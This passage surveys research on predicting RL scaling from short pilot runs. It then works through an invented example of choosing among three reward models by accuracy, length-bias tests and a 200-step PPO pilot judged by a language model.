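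Research on how well short runs predict long ones mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that performance under stable training recipes follows S-shaped curves that researchers can predict from smaller runs. Different recipes levelled off at different performance levels, so the one that improves fastest at first doesn't always end up best.

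*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths run roughly followed its curve, which kept rising with the logarithm of compute. The maths and code run levelled off, so the same kind of curve overestimated its later scores. Results on single benchmarks were noisier than the average across benchmarks, so a pilot's overall score is more reliable than its score on any one kind of prompt.

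Changing the size of the policy adds more uncertainty. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses runs on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict results at 72 billion, and finds that larger models learn more from the same compute and data, although the advantage shrinks with size. A pilot with a small policy may therefore underestimate how quickly the full run will learn. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to predict than pretraining because the training data change as the policy changes, and that earlier studies rarely checked their predictions against larger runs.

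A learned reward model makes prediction even harder, because quality can fall as well as level off. But Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. None of these studies tested whether short pilots rank learned reward models in the same order as full runs.

### An invented example with three candidates

A developer wants to train a 7-billion-parameter chat policy on four 80 GB GPUs and has three candidate reward models. Candidates A and B have 7 billion parameters each, and candidate C has 70 billion. A and C come from the policy's model family, and B comes from another. With a 7-billion-parameter value model, the networks need 252 GB in total with A or B and 378 GB with C. The GPUs have only 320 GB, so C's weights have to move to main memory whenever it isn't scoring, and each PPO step takes 40%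 longer.

| Test | A (7B) | B (7B, other family) | C (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| Accuracy on 300 pairs of the policy's answers | 67% | 61% | 70% |
| Correct choices reversed by paraphrasing | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Correct choices reversed by lengthening the worse answer | 8% | 22% | 6% |
| Best-of-4 win rate against an ordinary answer | 63% | 63% | 65% |
| Best-of-16 win rate against an ordinary answer | 69% | 60% | 72% |

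By validation accuracy, the order is C, B, A. On the policy's own answers, B drops to last place. A and B disagree on 60 of the 300 pairs, and A is right on 39 of them, which gives z = 2.3 in McNemar's test. B also reverses many of its choices when the worse answer gets longer, and its best-of-n win rate falls as n grows. These results point to the same weakness, so the developer drops B. If B's training data seem valuable, the developer can use them to train a new reward model from the policy's own family, in line with Malik and colleagues' advice to copy the recipe.

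C leads A by 3 points in accuracy on the policy's answers, but this could be chance (33 wins to 24, z = 1.2), so both go on to a 200-step pilot with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The judge compares each checkpoint with the starting policy on 500 prompts. Each reward model's gain is measured in standard deviations of its scores for the starting policy.

| Step | A: reward model's gain | A: judge's win rate | C: reward model's gain | C: judge's win rate |
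|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 57% | 0.5 | 57% |
| 80 | 1.1 | 62% | 1.0 | 62% |
| 120 | 1.5 | 64% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 160 | 1.9 | 61% | 1.7 | 67% |
| 200 | 2.2 | 57% | 2.0 | 66% |

The policy trained with A peaks at step 120. The judge's win rate then falls twice in a row while A's score keeps rising, and the total drop of 7 points is larger than the noise, so the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 120. The policy trained with C peaks later and slightly higher, and its 1-point drop at the end is within the noise.

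The judge then compares the two best checkpoints directly, and C's policy wins on 53% of 500 prompts, with an interval of ±4.4 points. C led in every test, so it is probably slightly better. But before the pilot, the developer had decided that C would need to win at least 55% to justify its longer steps and more complicated setup. The developer therefore chooses A, plans to stop the full run near the KL divergence at which A's pilot peaked, and keeps using the judge to check the policy during the run.

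The decision would have been reversed if C's policy had won 60% of the time, or if the policy had been meant mainly for maths or science problems that no program can check, since larger reward models have helped most with reasoning. If B had kept an accuracy of 73% on the policy's answers and passed the other two tests, it would have entered the pilot too. A and B cost the same to run, so the choice between them would have gone to the one with the higher peak.

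Showing that C's 3-point lead is real would take about 2,200 prompts, which is affordable with a language model as the judge. More prompts don't remove the variation between training runs, so the developer should also repeat A's pilot with another random seed. If A's peak moves by 3 points or more, the pilots can't separate A from C.
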